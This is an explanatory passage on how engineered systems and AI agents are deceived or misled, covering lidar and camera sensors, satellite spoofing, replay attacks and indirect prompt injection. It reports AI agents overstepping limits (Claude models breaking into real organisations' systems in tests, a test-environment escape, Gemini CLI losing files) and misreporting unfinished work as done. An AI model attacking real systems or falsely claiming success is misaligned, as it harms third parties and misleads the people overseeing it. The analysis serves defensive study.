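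A better experiment than comparing fleets would change only the sensors. A company could train its software with and without lidar and radar, then run both versions on the same roads. Waymo is well placed to do this. Researchers have done something similar on a small scale with the BEVFusion detector, which scored about half as well when they trained it on cameras alone. This suggests that lidar helps a great deal when training data is limited. Tesla has far more data, and the test penalises errors in position that might not matter on the road, so the gap for a finished car could be much smaller.

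### What lawmakers have done

A bill in New Jersey would require driverless cars to have two kinds of sensing in addition to cameras, such as lidar and radar. Tesla's current robotaxis wouldn't qualify. The rule would be easy to enforce, because an inspector could check it by looking at the car. But it doesn't require the sensors to work independently. A car whose software combines all the sensor data early could comply and still be unable to drive when its lidar fails, as BEVFusion's near-zero score without lidar shows. The rule would also exclude a future camera-only system, even one that had been proven safe.

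Lawmakers could instead require each car to pass tests with its cameras blinded by glare, fog or dust, and let the manufacturer choose how it passes. A car could then pass by slowing down or pulling over in time. But developers may tune their software to the tests, and no set of tests covers every condition on the road.

The European Union has been considering whether to approve FSD, which Tesla sells there as Tesla Assisted Driving. An EU-wide decision was due in October 2026, but on December 3 Musk was still hoping for approval that month, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026). Approval requires the support of at least 15 member states with 65% of the EU's population. At least twelve countries already allow the system individually. Italy, the first large market among them, joined in November.

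Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that the Dutch approval file for the system is sealed, so outsiders can't check how it performed in glare or fog. The European version requires an attentive driver. Approval across the EU would mean that regulators, like Dolgov, accept cameras as the sensors for a car that a person supervises.

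## Can someone deceive all of an agent's sensors at once?

A person can deliberately feed a sensor a false signal, which engineers call *spoofing*. The probabilities that designers measure for accidental faults don't apply to spoofing. Unrelated faults rarely affect two of a drone's three altimeters at once, and when they do, the two usually show different heights. Someone who can spoof two of the altimeters can make both read zero at the most harmful moment, and a majority vote among the three will always favor the false reading.

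Some older fault-detection software assumes that engineers know in advance what faulty readings look like. In *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019) argue that this assumption fails against an attacker, who can send any values. Their own method assumes instead that the attacker alters fewer than half of the sensors and keeps to the same ones. They consider the fixed set of sensors realistic if reaching another sensor takes a long time compared with the speed of the system.

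Software can also limit the damage from any one reading. *How to Secure Distributed Filters Under Sensor Attacks* (He, Ren and colleagues, 2020) does this by capping how far a reading can move the system's estimate. Suppose the software expects a height of 100 metres, the cap is 2 metres, and an altimeter reads zero. The estimate drops only to 98 metres, and estimates from other sensors can correct it. But if the cap is too small, the software also makes little use of correct readings when the height changes quickly.

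Neither method can tell a designer how many sensors an attacker will reach. That depends on how the sensors work and what they share.

### False satellite signals

Signals from navigation satellites are so weak when they reach an aircraft that a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Jamming drowns out the signals, and the crew usually notices at once. Spoofing replaces them with fake ones, so the receiver calculates a false position or time and may give no warning.

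A satellite navigation receiver that checks its own measurements needs six satellites to identify one false measurement, but a spoofer can imitate all the satellites together. A flight-software company quoted in Aviation Week's *Spoofing* warns that the check can pass if the counterfeit signals are consistent with one another. The six signals count as six sources against a broken satellite but only one against this spoofer, because they all arrive through the same antenna and one transmitter can fake them.

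IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 193% more reported spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023, compared with a 67% rise for jamming. Some of the increase may be due to crews getting better at recognising spoofing. Aircraft recordings don't depend on crews recognising interference. According to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), they show that aircraft lost the satellite signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 times in 2024 and, provisionally, 57.1 times in 2025. These figures don't count spoofing, in which the receiver still has a signal.

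Interference with satellite navigation is much worse in some places. Sweden and five neighbouring countries reported that jamming and spoofing disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. In April, interference affected more than 27% of flights in the region. The assembly of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization traced the interference to Russia, according to the Latvian Civil Aviation Agency.

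On November 25, 2026, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, listed 49 flight regions with interference in the previous 30 days and marked ten of them for spoofing. One sign of spoofing it looks for is an aircraft whose reported positions imply an impossible speed. This check wouldn't catch a false position that drifts slowly from the true one, so the list may miss some cases.

One false position can affect many instruments. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) describes false "pull up" warnings from the system that alerts pilots to terrain, some of which led crews to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Spoofing can also corrupt the aircraft's clock and the position it broadcasts to others. If a pilot checks the map against the terrain display, the two may agree because both use the same false position.

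An inertial navigation system is a better check. It uses the aircraft's own measured accelerations and rotations, so there is no radio signal to fake, but its position estimate drifts as small errors accumulate. If it can be wrong by 2 nautical miles after an hour, a satellite position that suddenly jumps 30 miles will stand out, but one that gradually shifts a mile from the true position over that hour won't.

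The inertial position also has to stay separate from the satellite position. Many aircraft blend the two to correct inertial drift, and EASA warns that spoofing can make the blended position wrong too. It recommends that crews compare the satellite position with ground radio beacons and the satellite time with other clocks. Before a flight into an affected area, airlines should also check that their backups don't rely on satellites.

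Ground beacons cost money to maintain, and the aviation industry had been moving away from them. A working group of pilots, controllers and manufacturers, quoted by Aviation Week, wants to reverse that trend. Beacons also send radio signals, so someone could fake them, but that would take additional transmitters on other frequencies.

### An object that both camera and lidar miss

Cameras and lidars work on different principles, and the usual tricks affect only one of them. A sticker changes how an object looks to a camera but barely changes the shape that a lidar measures. Designers of driverless cars have therefore treated the combination as a defence.

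Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, found a way to deceive a camera and a lidar with one object. They used a computer to make small changes to the shape of an ordinary item, such as a traffic cone, until the software for both sensors failed to recognise it. The altered cone looked only slightly worn or broken. The method works because an object's shape affects both how it looks in a camera image and the distances the lidar measures.

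The altered objects escaped detection more than 90% of the time in tests of three types of object, each with 100 recorded road scenes. The team also 3D-printed a small altered cone and placed it on a model road in front of a real camera and lidar. The sensors' software detected a normal cone at 19 of 20 positions and the altered one at two. In a driving simulator, Baidu's Apollo software stopped for the normal cone in all 100 runs and hit the altered cone in all 100. Both the camera and lidar channels had missed the altered cone before fusion, so no method of combining their detections could have recovered it.

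The team assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the car's software worked, and they didn't test a full-size car on a road. Still, objects designed for one program also deceived others about 75% of the time. The best of the simple defences they tried, which smoothed the sensor data, cut the attack's success rate to 66%. They thought radar might help, but shape affects radar reflections too.

Attacking each sensor by a different method would be harder because, as the same team points out, it would cost more and the attacker would have to synchronise the methods precisely. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, simulated such an attack, making a nonexistent object appear to both camera and lidar. They conclude that the threat is practical, but a digital simulation can't show how hard it would be to aim two attacks at a moving car. Few of the 48 earlier studies they reviewed examined combined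 sensors, and real-world testing was limited.

### Replaying yesterday's readings

An attacker can produce consistent false readings by replaying real ones recorded earlier. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Ralph Langner, a German security consultant, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and played them in a loop to the control room while it interfered with the plant's valves. Operators and automatic alarms received readings that agreed with one another because they had all been recorded during normal operation.

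More sensors on the same controllers would not have helped, because the worm could have replayed their readings too. A pressure gauge with its own wire to the control room might have exposed the deception.

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed another defence in 2009. The controller adds a small random variation, called a *watermark*, to its commands and checks whether the readings respond to it. Recorded readings reflect the variations in old commands, so they don't match the new ones.

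Suppose a furnace controller randomly adds or removes a little heat every minute to check whether its temperature readings are live or replayed from an earlier recording. Each change raises or lowers the next live reading by 0.2 degrees, but other disturbances typically change it by about 1 degree, so one reading isn't enough to tell. The controller therefore takes each reading's difference from the temperature expected without the heat change, reverses the sign if it had removed heat, and averages the results. The average is about 0.2 for live readings and about zero for replayed ones. After 400 readings, chance typically moves the average by only 0.05, so the controller can tell the two apart.

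If the variation were twice as large, 100 readings would be enough, but the watermark would also disturb the furnace's temperature twice as much. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) explains that engineers judge watermarks by both the detection rate and the loss of control performance. Choosing the best compromise normally requires an accurate model of the plant. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that learns the plant's behaviour as the plant runs and adjusts the watermark accordingly.

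A watermark can fail against an attacker who can see the current commands and calculate the sensor readings they should produce. Stuxnet ran on the plant's controllers, so it might have been able to read a watermark. But to fake the matching readings, it would have needed an accurate simulation of the centrifuges, which is much harder to produce than a 21-second recording.

### Text that an agent takes as an instruction

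A language model receives its user's request and the contents of the pages it reads as one sequence of text, and it can confuse the two. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by placing text in a web page, email or file that the agent takes as an instruction. For example, a user may ask an agent to summarise some emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger.

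Injected text can do more harm than a false altitude reading from a faulty lidar, which can't change the landing software. The text can change what an agent is trying to do, and can even lead it to skip the check that would have exposed the problem.

In March 2026, Mateusz Dziemian and colleagues published results from a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 leading models. An attack counted as a success if the agent did something harmful and didn't reveal it in its final answer to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

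Even a 0.5% chance of success is a serious risk if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had that chance, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 63%.

How often deception succeeds also depends on what the agent is doing. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a single attempt to deceive it succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a more restricted programming test, no attempts succeeded. Companies have since released newer models, which may be harder to deceive.

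Tests of defences can be misleading if the attacks are fixed in advance. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Like records of accidental faults, the original rates didn't account for an opponent who responds to the design.

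### Pages and signs made for machines

A website can also show an agent a different page from the one it shows people. Shaked Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, demonstrated in 2025 that a site can recognise an agent's browser by its technical traits and send it a version of the page with hidden instructions. That year, the security company SPLX built a test site that showed people an ordinary profile of a fictional designer but showed AI tools a damaging one, which the tools repeated as fact.

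A user who opens the page to check the agent's work will see nothing wrong. The agent could fetch the page again through an ordinary browser and compare the two versions. But many pages change between visits for harmless reasons, such as new advertisements, so a difference doesn't prove deception.

Printed signs can also mislead robots and vehicles guided by vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text together. Luis Burbano and colleagues (2025) found that such signs changed the decisions of a simulated driving system in up to 81.8% of trials and misled a system for tracking objects from the air in up to 95.5%. The signs also misled a small real vehicle.

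A second camera would probably not help, because it would capture the same words on the sign. A separate braking system that uses lidar to measure the distance to obstacles doesn't read signs, so it could still stop the vehicle before it hit someone. But it couldn't correct the route if a sign sent the vehicle down the wrong street.

### Recording where data came from

Designers can restrict what any outside text can do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads web pages and emails but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the plan and records where each piece of data came from.

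Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Anna's latest email. The plan is fixed before either model reads that email, so the email's text can't add a step that deletes files, but it could still supply a false address. Before sending the report, the software checks where the address came from and whether the rules allow the report to go there. If they don't, it can block the action or ask the user.

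With this protection, agents complete fewer tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The difference is modest because a planner can often predict the steps of such tasks. The steps are harder to predict when an agent follows instructions in a file, such as a list of jobs from the user's manager, because the file is supposed to determine its actions.

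The loss in performance is greater when an agent works through a computer screen, because what it should click next often depends on what appears. In 2026, Hanna Foerster and colleagues adapted the approach by having a model write a plan with branches for the screens the agent might encounter. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the defence. An attacker could still change the screen so that the agent took the wrong branch of an approved plan.

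Provenance records can't show whether data is true. If a hotel's page gives a false price, the software will correctly record that the price came from that page. Catching the error requires checking the price against a source the hotel doesn't control.

### When another sensor helps against an attacker

A further source helps when deceiving it costs the attacker a separate effort. The table applies this test to the cases above.

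| Deception | Extra source that the same effort deceives | Extra source that needs a separate effort |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite signals | more satellites, or a second receiver of the same kind | an inertial system kept apart from the satellite data |
| Object shaped to escape detection | probably another camera and lidar of the same type beside the first | possibly radar, which shape can also affect |
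| Replayed plant readings | more sensors on the same controller | a separately wired gauge |
| Instructions in a web page | probably a second language model that reads the page | a record from a source the attacker can't edit |
| Misleading sign | a second camera | lidar that controls the brakes directly |

Sensors whose accidental faults are independent may still be vulnerable to the same attack. Two receivers from different manufacturers may never share a software bug, but one false signal can reach both. Conversely, an intruder would have to break in twice to tamper with two identical gauges on separate, locked circuits, even though the gauges may share a manufacturing flaw.

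Faking each source separately can also become cheaper. State-owned spoofing systems are powerful and long-range, but a Honeywell manager told Aviation Week that other groups can now get fairly inexpensive ones. A source that was too expensive to fake when engineers designed a system may therefore become affordable to fake while the system is still in use.

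## What do software agents take on trust, and how does it go wrong?

A software agent can form a false picture of its environment even when nobody is trying to deceive it. The agent works in a loop. A language model writes a *tool call*, a request such as "create this folder" or "send this email". An ordinary program carries out the request and returns a text response. The model uses that response and everything earlier in the transcript to write the next call. The loop usually ends when the model sends the user a message that the job is done.

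The model's only information about the disk and the mail server comes from these responses, so its picture of the environment is whatever the transcript implies. If an early response is false, it stays in the transcript and is part of the input to every later decision.

### What the tool reports and what it changed

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) describe a tool call by its action, its response, and the state of the world before and after. They call a tool *atomic* if the response always matches the change in the world, so that an action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. They argue that most agent designs assume tools are atomic, but that many real services are not. They list four ways the response can fail to match the effect.

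| Gap | Example | What the agent may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the action succeeded | a server sends a welcome email, but its reply gets lost | the email didn't go out |
| Stale read | an agent changes an address, then reads an old copy of the record | the change failed |
| Partial completion | a tool creates an invoice with no amount and reports success | the invoice is complete |
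| Change made by someone else | another customer books the last seat after the agent looked | the seat is still free |

An agent that wrongly believes a job has failed, for example after a timeout, may do it again. Sending a welcome email twice is only a nuisance, but repeating a payment charges the customer twice. When a job is only partly completed, the agent makes the opposite mistake and moves on as if it were finished.

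Stale reads can mislead even a careful agent. Many online services keep several copies of their data and update them at slightly different times. An agent that rereads a record right after changing it may reach a copy that doesn't have the change yet, so its check gives the wrong answer.

When someone else changes the data, the agent's information goes out of date, like the rooftop scan at Tolleson, even though every response it received may have been true at the time. Mansoor and colleagues point out that the agent can end up with a false belief even when both it and the tool work correctly.

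### The missing folder

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at a cybersecurity company, lost a set of files to Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs commands on the user's computer. The site frontpage, which copies discussions from the programmers' forum Hacker News, reproduces parts of his published account along with the comments.

Gupta asked Gemini to rename its working folder and move the files in it to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, Gemini correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder while working inside it. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but Gemini issued the commands to move the files as if it had succeeded.

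Gupta looked on his desktop for the new folder and couldn't find it, according to a news account reprinted by Slashdot. After several failed searches, Gemini wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread its move commands as successful. The original folder was empty. Gemini added that security restrictions prevented it from searching anywhere else, which by its account meant it couldn't inspect the place where it had sent the files.

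Nobody has established exactly what happened to the files. According to Gupta, the destination folder did not exist, so Windows renamed each file to the folder's name, and each one overwrote the last. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* repeats this explanation. But Gupta warned that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command and had written the analysis with the help of AI. One commenter replied that Windows won't move several files to the same name, and another said that it creates the missing folder.

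Gemini's confession doesn't settle the question either, because the model wrote it from the same transcript that had misled it. Gupta's own search of the desktop is better evidence because it didn't depend on the transcript.

Whatever Windows did, the agent made the same kind of mistake as the MK30's landing software by taking an irreversible step based on one unconfirmed piece of information. If the security restrictions allowed the agent to look for the new folder, doing so before moving anything would have exposed the error while all the files were still in place. Gupta had kept his experiments in a separate test folder, which limited the loss.

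A tool's response can also go wrong on its way to the model. A commenter in the same discussion had used coding agents whose software didn't tell the model whether a command had failed, or cut the output so short that it was useless. *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user's complaint about another Google coding tool, describes a worse failure. When the user accepted the agent's changes, the tool wrote no files to the disk, but the agent still reported success and supplied test results for code that didn't exist. Nobody has independently confirmed this account.

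### Real companies in a supposed simulation

An agent's operators can also give it a false belief. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. In these tests, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a secret hidden on another machine.

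The prompt told the models that their environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the secret. When the models came across real systems, they treated them as part of the exercise.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 runs. It found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

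| Model | Evidence that the target was real | What the model inferred | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | it recognised the company's systems as real | in two runs, that the real company must be part of the exercise | continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | genuine security certificates, a correct date, and outside systems that reacted to its actions | that the environment was staged | continued |
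| An internal research model (one run) | the machine was in a cloud account unconnected with the exercise | that the target was real | stopped |

Early in the run, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, and reasoned that its plan would then be a real attack and "NOT okay". It dismissed the possibility because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment. The certificates were genuine and the date was right, but they may have looked wrong because a model's training data ends some time before people use the model. When automated scanners on the internet reacted to its actions, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

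Like the software on ispace's first lander, Mythos 5 relied on a firm assumption about where it was and used it to explain away each conflicting reading.

Anthropic notes that test designers deliberately include realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that a model has left the simulation. The unconnected cloud account was much more informative.

Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is in a simulation, then finds an account of this kind, which is 50 times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall to about 2 to 1. A simulation is still more likely, but there is now about a one in three chance that the model is attacking a real company. The model should stop well before it is sure the company is real, because if it is in a simulation, stopping only leaves a test unfinished.

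Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models were not pursuing goals of their own. It argues mainly that they did what the prompt asked while holding a false belief. This describes most of the behaviour fairly, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, since that model recognised the systems as real and kept going. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, regardless of what it believed.

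This is Anthropic's interpretation of its own models. When it published the post, it was arranging an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The newest of the three models stopped, but Anthropic warns against concluding from this that newer models are safer, because these were separate incidents and not a controlled comparison.

Unlike an injected instruction, the false statement in the prompt came from a source the models had good reason to trust, so recording where each piece of text came from wouldn't have helped. Anthropic and Irregular could have caught the error by testing the connection before the exercises began. Neither knew the connection was open until the review in July, although the earliest incident was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

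### How often agents report work they haven't done

A *false success* occurs when an agent reports a task as done but the state of the environment shows otherwise. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines how common this is in 9,876 customer-service runs by models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The runs came from tau2-bench, which tests agents with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program grades each run by comparing the final state with the correct one, so the grade doesn't depend on what the agent says.

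Advani labelled each of the agents' 1,730 failures by searching the agent's closing message for phrases used to claim success, such as "has been processed", or admit failure, such as "unable". A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them.

False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks. Since the agents completed most tasks correctly, false successes occurred in about one run in ten. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, roughly 12% of the success claims in these two domains were false.

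The rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, even though the Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani found that it tended to produce arguments that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where agents write programs to carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps. The agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agents marked 75.8% as successes. This figure covers only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded "fail", and the runs used older models such as GPT-4o, so it isn't a general rate for current agents.

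### A second party who can look

In the telecoms tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer in these tasks can check the state independently, so an agent that claims to have fixed a phone may hear from the customer that it still doesn't work. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records.

Advani does not conclude that the second observer caused the drop. There was only one domain of this kind, and the 3% represents just 15 runs. Telecoms tasks also differ from the others in their tools and in what the agent has to do. Repairing a connection may give an agent fewer chances to make false claims than issuing a refund does.

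The labels are a less likely explanation for the low share of false successes in telecoms. The phrases that Advani searched for might suit refunds better than phone repairs, so the search would miss some false successes. But it left only 18% of the telecoms failures unclassified, and even if all of those were false successes, the share would be 21%, less than half the rate in the other two domains.

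A proper test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can see the result. If false successes were less common when the customer could see the result, that visibility would be the likely cause.

### Can another model tell?

Companies often ask a second language model to read an agent's transcript and judge whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested five such judges on 295 of the customer-service runs and scored them by *AUROC*, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

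The highest score by any judge was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent didn't have, made little difference.

Advani attributes this to the judges' reliance on confident language. When he compared failed runs, the judges were usually more suspicious of those in which the agent admitted failure than of those in which it claimed success. The judge may also miss the agent's errors because language models from different companies often make the same ones.

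The best judge reached only 0.54 on AppWorld, but the judges there saw a list of the agent's calls without the responses, so they may not have had enough information. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

A much simpler program did better than any of them. It learned from labelled examples which words and phrases tend to appear in false successes, and it scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When Advani used each method to pick a tenth of the runs for a person to review, this program caught 72% of the false successes. The best judge caught 13%, and picking at random would catch 10%.

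The program still doesn't check the state of anything. Half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. In a small trial, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed its verdict in 20% to 25% of cases.

### Contradictions that agents ignored

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked at whether agents usually have no sign that anything is wrong when a false success occurs. In one example, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. When the run ended 81 turns later, it was still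 reporting that it was waiting.

The main results are based on 95 failed runs from two public collections. The runs came from six *multi-agent systems*, in which several agents with different roles pass work to one another. Most of the runs involved answering research questions. A language model, Claude, read each transcript in full and followed a written protocol to record where the error began, how it spread and whether anything contradicted it before the run failed.

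In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the transcript contained contradicting evidence before the failure. Agents acted on it in seven of those runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent received the evidence but didn't use it. Usually the agent never mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

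Something flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had led to the error, so the problem came back in another form.

The collections contain only failures, so the 88% does not measure how often agents ignore contradictions overall. Suppose agents meet contradicting evidence in 1,000 runs. In 900 they use it and complete the task, and in nearly all of the other 100 they ignore it and fail. A collection of failures would include only those 100 runs. Accident reports also leave out successes.

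The method has other weaknesses. A reader who knows that a run failed can find contradictions more easily. No people labelled the same transcripts with the protocol, so nobody knows how closely they would agree with Claude. In 88 of the runs, people had already marked the decisive mistake, and the starting point Claude chose was within one step of it 59% of the time. The sample wasn't random, and many of the runs were short despite the paper's title. In the largest group, of 59 runs, half had about nine steps or fewer.

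False responses from tools played a small part in these failures. Wang and colleagues traced 42% of the errors to poor decisions made with adequate information, and 26% to agents that invented a fact or result. A faulty tool or outside service was the first cause of failure in only eight runs. But these tests took place in closed environments, and in 92 of the runs no agent changed anything shared with others. Lost replies, stale copies and changes by other people had little chance to occur, so they may matter more when agents handle real orders and payments.

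The team also found false reports that came from the program surrounding the agents, not from any agent. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the agent in charge, which ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed its own final answer. Wang and colleagues found this with a simple text search, so the finding doesn't depend on Claude's labels. The collection's creators had blamed 21 of the 25 failures on other agents, most often the one that browsed the web.

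## How can a software agent check the state of things for itself?

To check the state of things, an agent has to take a new reading from its environment, such as by looking up a customer's record, because rereading its transcript gives it no new evidence. It also can't rely on error messages to prompt this check. On one set of airline customer-service tasks, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78% of failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

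### Checking before trying again

Suppose an agent has to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. Its request to the mail service times out, so the agent doesn't know whether the message was sent. Trying again may be necessary, or it may give the customer two messages.

Mansoor and colleagues wrote a wrapper for such cases, a program that sits between the language model and its tools. It works as follows:

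1. The wrapper sends the request with a key, a code that identifies this particular job.
2. If the service clearly reports success or failure, the wrapper passes that on.
3. If the response is ambiguous, such as a timeout, the wrapper waits briefly and then reads the record to check whether the message went out.
4. If the answer is true, it reports success and sends nothing more.
5. If the answer is unknown, it waits and checks again, up to a set limit.
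6. If the answer is false, it sends the request again with the same key.

Engineers call this an *idempotency key*. A service that supports such keys records each one it handles. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the first result without repeating the action.

The wrapper calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the time, rounded to an interval such as ten minutes. If the model itself repeats the call in the next interval, the key will be different and the service will treat the call as a new job. If the agent needs to send the same message twice within one interval, the service will drop the second one.

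The check in step 3 has to cover everything the action should have changed. For an invoice, it must check the amount as well as whether the invoice exists. The wrapper can't determine what counts as success from a request, so a programmer has to write a check for each kind of action.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulation with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model. They ran 300 episodes, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and method. At the highest fault level, requests had a 35% chance of timing out after the agent sent them.

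| Task | Faults | Duplicates without wrapper | Duplicates with wrapper | Success without wrapper | Success with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome a customer | low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Welcome a customer | medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Welcome a customer | high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record an invoice | medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
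| Record an invoice | high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

The wrapper greatly reduced duplicates, but the comparison probably overstates how much it would help a careful agent, because the agent without the wrapper had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The samples are also small. Mansoor and colleagues describe the fall in duplicates as significant in every setting, but their p-values for the customer task are 0.0502 at the low fault level and 0.0622 at the medium level, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Their measure of success also evidently allowed some duplicates, since the wrapped agent succeeded in every customer run at the high fault level even though 20% of those runs contained one.

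A separate set of customer runs at medium faults tested the parts of the method. Retrying without checking succeeded about 58% of the time, with a duplicate rate of about 42%. Checking without ever retrying succeeded about 80% of the time, with a duplicate rate of about 20%. The full method succeeded about 72% of the time, with a duplicate rate of about 28%. Most of the method's benefit therefore came from checking, and each retry created another chance for a duplicate. Checking without retrying would probably do worse with a service that often loses requests before acting on them.

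### When the request is still on its way

An agent can read a record correctly and still duplicate an action. Suppose a request to send a customer a message times out at noon. At 12:01 the agent looks in the sent mail folder, finds nothing and sends the request again. At 12:02 the original request goes through, and the customer gets the message twice.

Li (2026) proved in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone can't rule out a duplicated action unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. Until a delayed request arrives, the agent's readings are the same as if the request had been lost. An agent that always finishes the job even when a request is lost must eventually resend it, and the original may still arrive after that.

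Li ran 25,930 simulated episodes with nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When a message or payment had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying and created duplicates in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still on its way, they created duplicates in 56%. When the network delivered one request twice, duplicates occurred in 74%, because the agents saw no reason to check.

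Keys reduced duplicates much more than better checking did. In a test with four of the models, Li changed the simulated services so that every action that could create a duplicate accepted a key, and told the agents about this option. The agents used keys in 98% of episodes, and duplicates across all the faults fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key at first or changed it when they retried.

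Waiting longer works only if the delay has a short, known limit. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to exactly one action in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour raised the figure to only 84%, and the average episode took about 50 simulated minutes. With keys, agents reached 92% in about one minute, but an agent can't add keys to a service that doesn't support them.

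### Correcting the final report

A check can also correct what an agent tells its user, even if it is too late to change the action. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) tested this with 144 matched pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same task, model, starting state and fault, but only one let the agent check the actual state before its final report. The faults were false tool responses that reported success when the change had not been made, or failure when it had.

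The check reduced the rate of wrong final claims by 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 38), a net reduction of 40 wrong claims over the 144 pairs. In a smaller test of 27 pairs, where tools completed only part of a job but reported all of it as done, the check reduced the rate by 52 percentage points.

The benefit varied a lot between models. The rate of wrong claims fell by 0.48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.35 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but didn't change for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the run records, GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence and could use it. It already reported cautiously enough to avoid these wrong claims without the check. But a cautious report may still leave the user to find out what happened.

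Wang deliberately triggered the faults, so the results can't show how many wrong claims a check would prevent in ordinary use. The agents also had access to an accurate reading of the state, whereas a real service may return an old copy.

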